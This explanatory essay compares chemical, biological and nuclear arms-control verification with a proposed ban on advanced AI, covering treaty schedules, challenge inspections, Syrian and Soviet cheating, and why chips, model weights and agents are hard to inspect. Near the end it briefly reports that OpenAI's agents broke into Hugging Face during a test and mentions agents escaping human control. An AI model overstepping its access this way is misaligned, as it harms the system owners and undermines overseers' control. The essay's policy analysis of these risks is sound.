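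A waterworks can lawfully store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it into cylinders to drop on a town. As The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, the ban applies to purposes so that it also covers chemicals not yet developed. The rule on quantities makes intentions easier to check. If a waterworks uses ten tonnes of chlorine a year and has 500 tonnes in its yard, the operator has to explain the excess.

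The criterion doesn't tell inspectors where to go, since much of the chemical industry handles something toxic. The treaty therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin, and some of their key precursors. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total.
- Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas.
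- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

The schedules largely determine what governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit, although inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, confirms in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that any chemical intended for use as a weapon is banned, listed or not. This includes chlorine, which is on none of the schedules. Because the ban depends on intended use, a chemist cannot evade it by inventing a new poison, but inspectors still need the schedules to have something to count.

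### Adding the Novichok agents

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent linked to Soviet research. The attack breached the general purpose criterion, but the poison was not on any schedule. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into Novichoks in 2011 and found no reliable information about them.

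*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how members updated Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals in October 2018, and Russia proposed five groups. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the joint proposal and rejected Russia's, largely because one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the Council's support for the joint proposal, and Burundi to its rejection of Russia's, which sent both proposals to the full conference of members. In November 2019, after Russia had dropped the disputed group, the conference adopted both by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

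The joint proposal described families of molecules so that a chemist couldn't avoid the list by changing a few atoms. Each molecule has four positions that can vary. Two can each hold a hydrogen atom or any of 879 carbon chains, which gives 880 options each. The other two hold a pair of chains, with 386,760 possible combinations. That makes 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 3 × 10^11 molecules, not counting those with chains that form rings. Russia's narrower version of the same families covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad families might include chemicals with fairly low toxicity, which is a common drawback of lists that are hard to evade.

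The updated lists still had gaps, even though they covered 300 billion molecules. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the update, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted agent that combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The attack was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion applies whether or not a chemical is listed.

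### What inspectors destroyed and what they missed

New members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had 30 days to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and ten years to destroy the weapons while inspectors watched. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, missed an extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed every declared stockpile.

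This was a remarkable achievement, but it depended on states telling the truth about what they had. For states that lie, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes as "any time, anywhere" with no right of refusal. But the host country can take up to 108 hours to let inspectors into a site and may cover sensitive equipment.

From 1997 to July 2025, no state requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Director-General reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the organisation's staff cannot start an investigation themselves. A government that requests a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another of cheating, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. After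 the Navalny poisoning, 45 states put formal questions to Russia but did not request an inspection. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have identified the culprit and is certain that it would have divided members further. In March 2026, France and other states again chose a milder procedure, a joint request for clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

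Many members would not be ready to receive inspectors at short notice. By May 2025, 51 had not designated entry points for inspection teams, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. The OPCW has instead sent missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere under arrangements made for each case. The British bill and MIRI's draft treaty would both use challenge inspections to find hidden AI work. The chemical weapons record suggests that such a power may go unused if only governments can invoke it against each other.

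Syria shows that a determined government can join a ban, accept inspections and still violate it. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over. But Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) recounts how a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote.

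Inspectors had known since 2014 that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was unreliable, but they could search properly for the missing weapons only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as traces of chemical warfare agents in decaying buried barrels. Other evidence had gone missing, including 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria's new authorities had reported the site to the OPCW.

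### A similar ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that they can't justify for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. But the convention has no schedules, inspectors or mandatory declarations. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

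The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and signed it on the first day. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The programme's full scale emerged only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the treaty.

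Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons program, since Biopreparat also did real medical work that could serve as cover. But the United States publicly raised its suspicions about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in 1980, and a right to visit the city would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to keep blaming tainted meat.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The United States rejected the 210-page draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence research and companies' trade secrets. Other states had objections too, but the American refusal ended the talks.

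The argument about catching cheats had some force, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial within days, using the same tanks that make vaccines, and sterilise them before inspectors arrive. Supporters replied that visits would still make a large secret programme riskier and more expensive. The American worry about biodefence became easier to understand that September, when The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could. American officials considered the project protective, a purpose the treaty allows.

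### What the nuclear numbers mean

Hernandez, the lawyer who wants an AGI ban modeled on nuclear treaties, says in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that those treaties succeeded by banning specific quantities and activities. The figures she cites are real, but they serve different purposes.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Sets how small a diversion inspectors aim to detect |
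| 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The IAEA | The same |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among exporters | Exporters should normally refuse to sell missiles this capable, but may build their own |
| Zero-yield tests | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 | Would ban all nuclear explosions, but is not in force |

The IAEA calls the first two figures "significant quantities", meaning roughly the amounts from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Japan lawfully owns over 40 tonnes of plutonium, more than 5,000 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to make or acquire them, without setting any limit in kilograms. One of those other members would therefore break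 the treaty by building a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than a significant quantity.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to enter into force. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already work and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, though they might miss a very small explosion.

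The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties therefore ban a weapon or a purpose in general terms and leave most of the measuring to separate rules, an approach Hernandez advises against. The annotated AI treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the IAEA agreed inspection details with each country, outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Keeping these rules separate lets officials change a detection goal or an inspection method without renegotiating the ban.

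Her main point still holds, though, because inspectors need something measurable to find a breach in time. At a plutonium plant, they add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount they measure. If the plant started with 500 kg, received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg, it should have 550 kg. If inspectors measure 540 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than a significant quantity, and they can demand an explanation before anyone has built a bomb.

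Measurement error limits even this method. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1 percent, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

### Chips, weights and agents

AI chips are the best candidate for inspection of this kind. They come from a few factories, inspectors can count them without measurement error, and a register like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would supply the baseline, though it would not include smuggled chips.

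But a chip is more like a centrifuge than a lump of plutonium. A centrifuge can enrich uranium to about 4 percent for a power station or 90 percent for a bomb, and inspectors can often tell which from particles of dust. A chip can train a banned model or answer customers' questions, and neither use leaves physical traces. Buried barrels in Syria still held traces of chemical agents years later, whereas the operator of a data centre could wipe its records in minutes. The 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for giving inspectors access would be far too long. The annotated AI treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, but even that would leave time to delete files, so continuous monitoring would matter more than surprise visits.

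Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, are much harder to control than plutonium. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can't detect stolen weights by checking for a shortfall, as they do with plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. No state could declare how many copies of a freely downloadable model exist on its territory. Inspectors could establish a baseline count only for models that a few companies have kept private, and only if nobody has leaked them.

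The software that turns a model into an agent is even harder to control, since the basic loop can be a few lines long. Agent software and weights are more like germs than plutonium, because they can be multiplied from a small sample and the equipment has many lawful uses. The failures of the Biological Weapons Convention are therefore the more relevant warning. AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of chips.

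Legislators would also have trouble choosing a significant quantity for AI. Physicists can calculate roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody can calculate how skilled an agent must be to escape human control. Jackson and colleagues point to a similar problem in risk assessment. Nuclear engineers can specify in advance how a plant might fail, but general-purpose AI works in settings too open-ended for anyone to list every possible failure.

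A general purpose criterion would let the British security firm improve its agent's hacking skill, because defending clients is a peaceful purpose. But the criterion depends on intent, and many supporters of AI bans fear harm that nobody intends. For example, OpenAI only wanted to run a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule on types and quantities carries over better to AI. A regulator could ask why an agent that books hotel rooms needs to be able to break into banks. The developer might answer that general-purpose models acquire many skills together, and that nobody knows how to remove one cleanly.

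Inspection has also worked best where states gave up little by joining a treaty. By the 1990s most armies had little use for chemical weapons, and the United States had already decided to destroy most of its own. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty weren't building a bomb, and the treaty promised them help with nuclear power. The Soviet Union and Syria wanted their banned weapons and kept them. The United States and China expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military power, so they would have strong reasons to cheat on a ban. That might change if both governments came to believe that a superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else. Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because their effects were so hard to control.

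The amount of cheating that would be acceptable under an AI ban depends on how dangerous the banned AI is. According to the annotations to the AI treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The annotations treat a single superintelligence as comparable to a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons. On that view, an AI ban that failed four times in half a century would be a catastrophe, even though the same record counts as a success for nuclear weapons.
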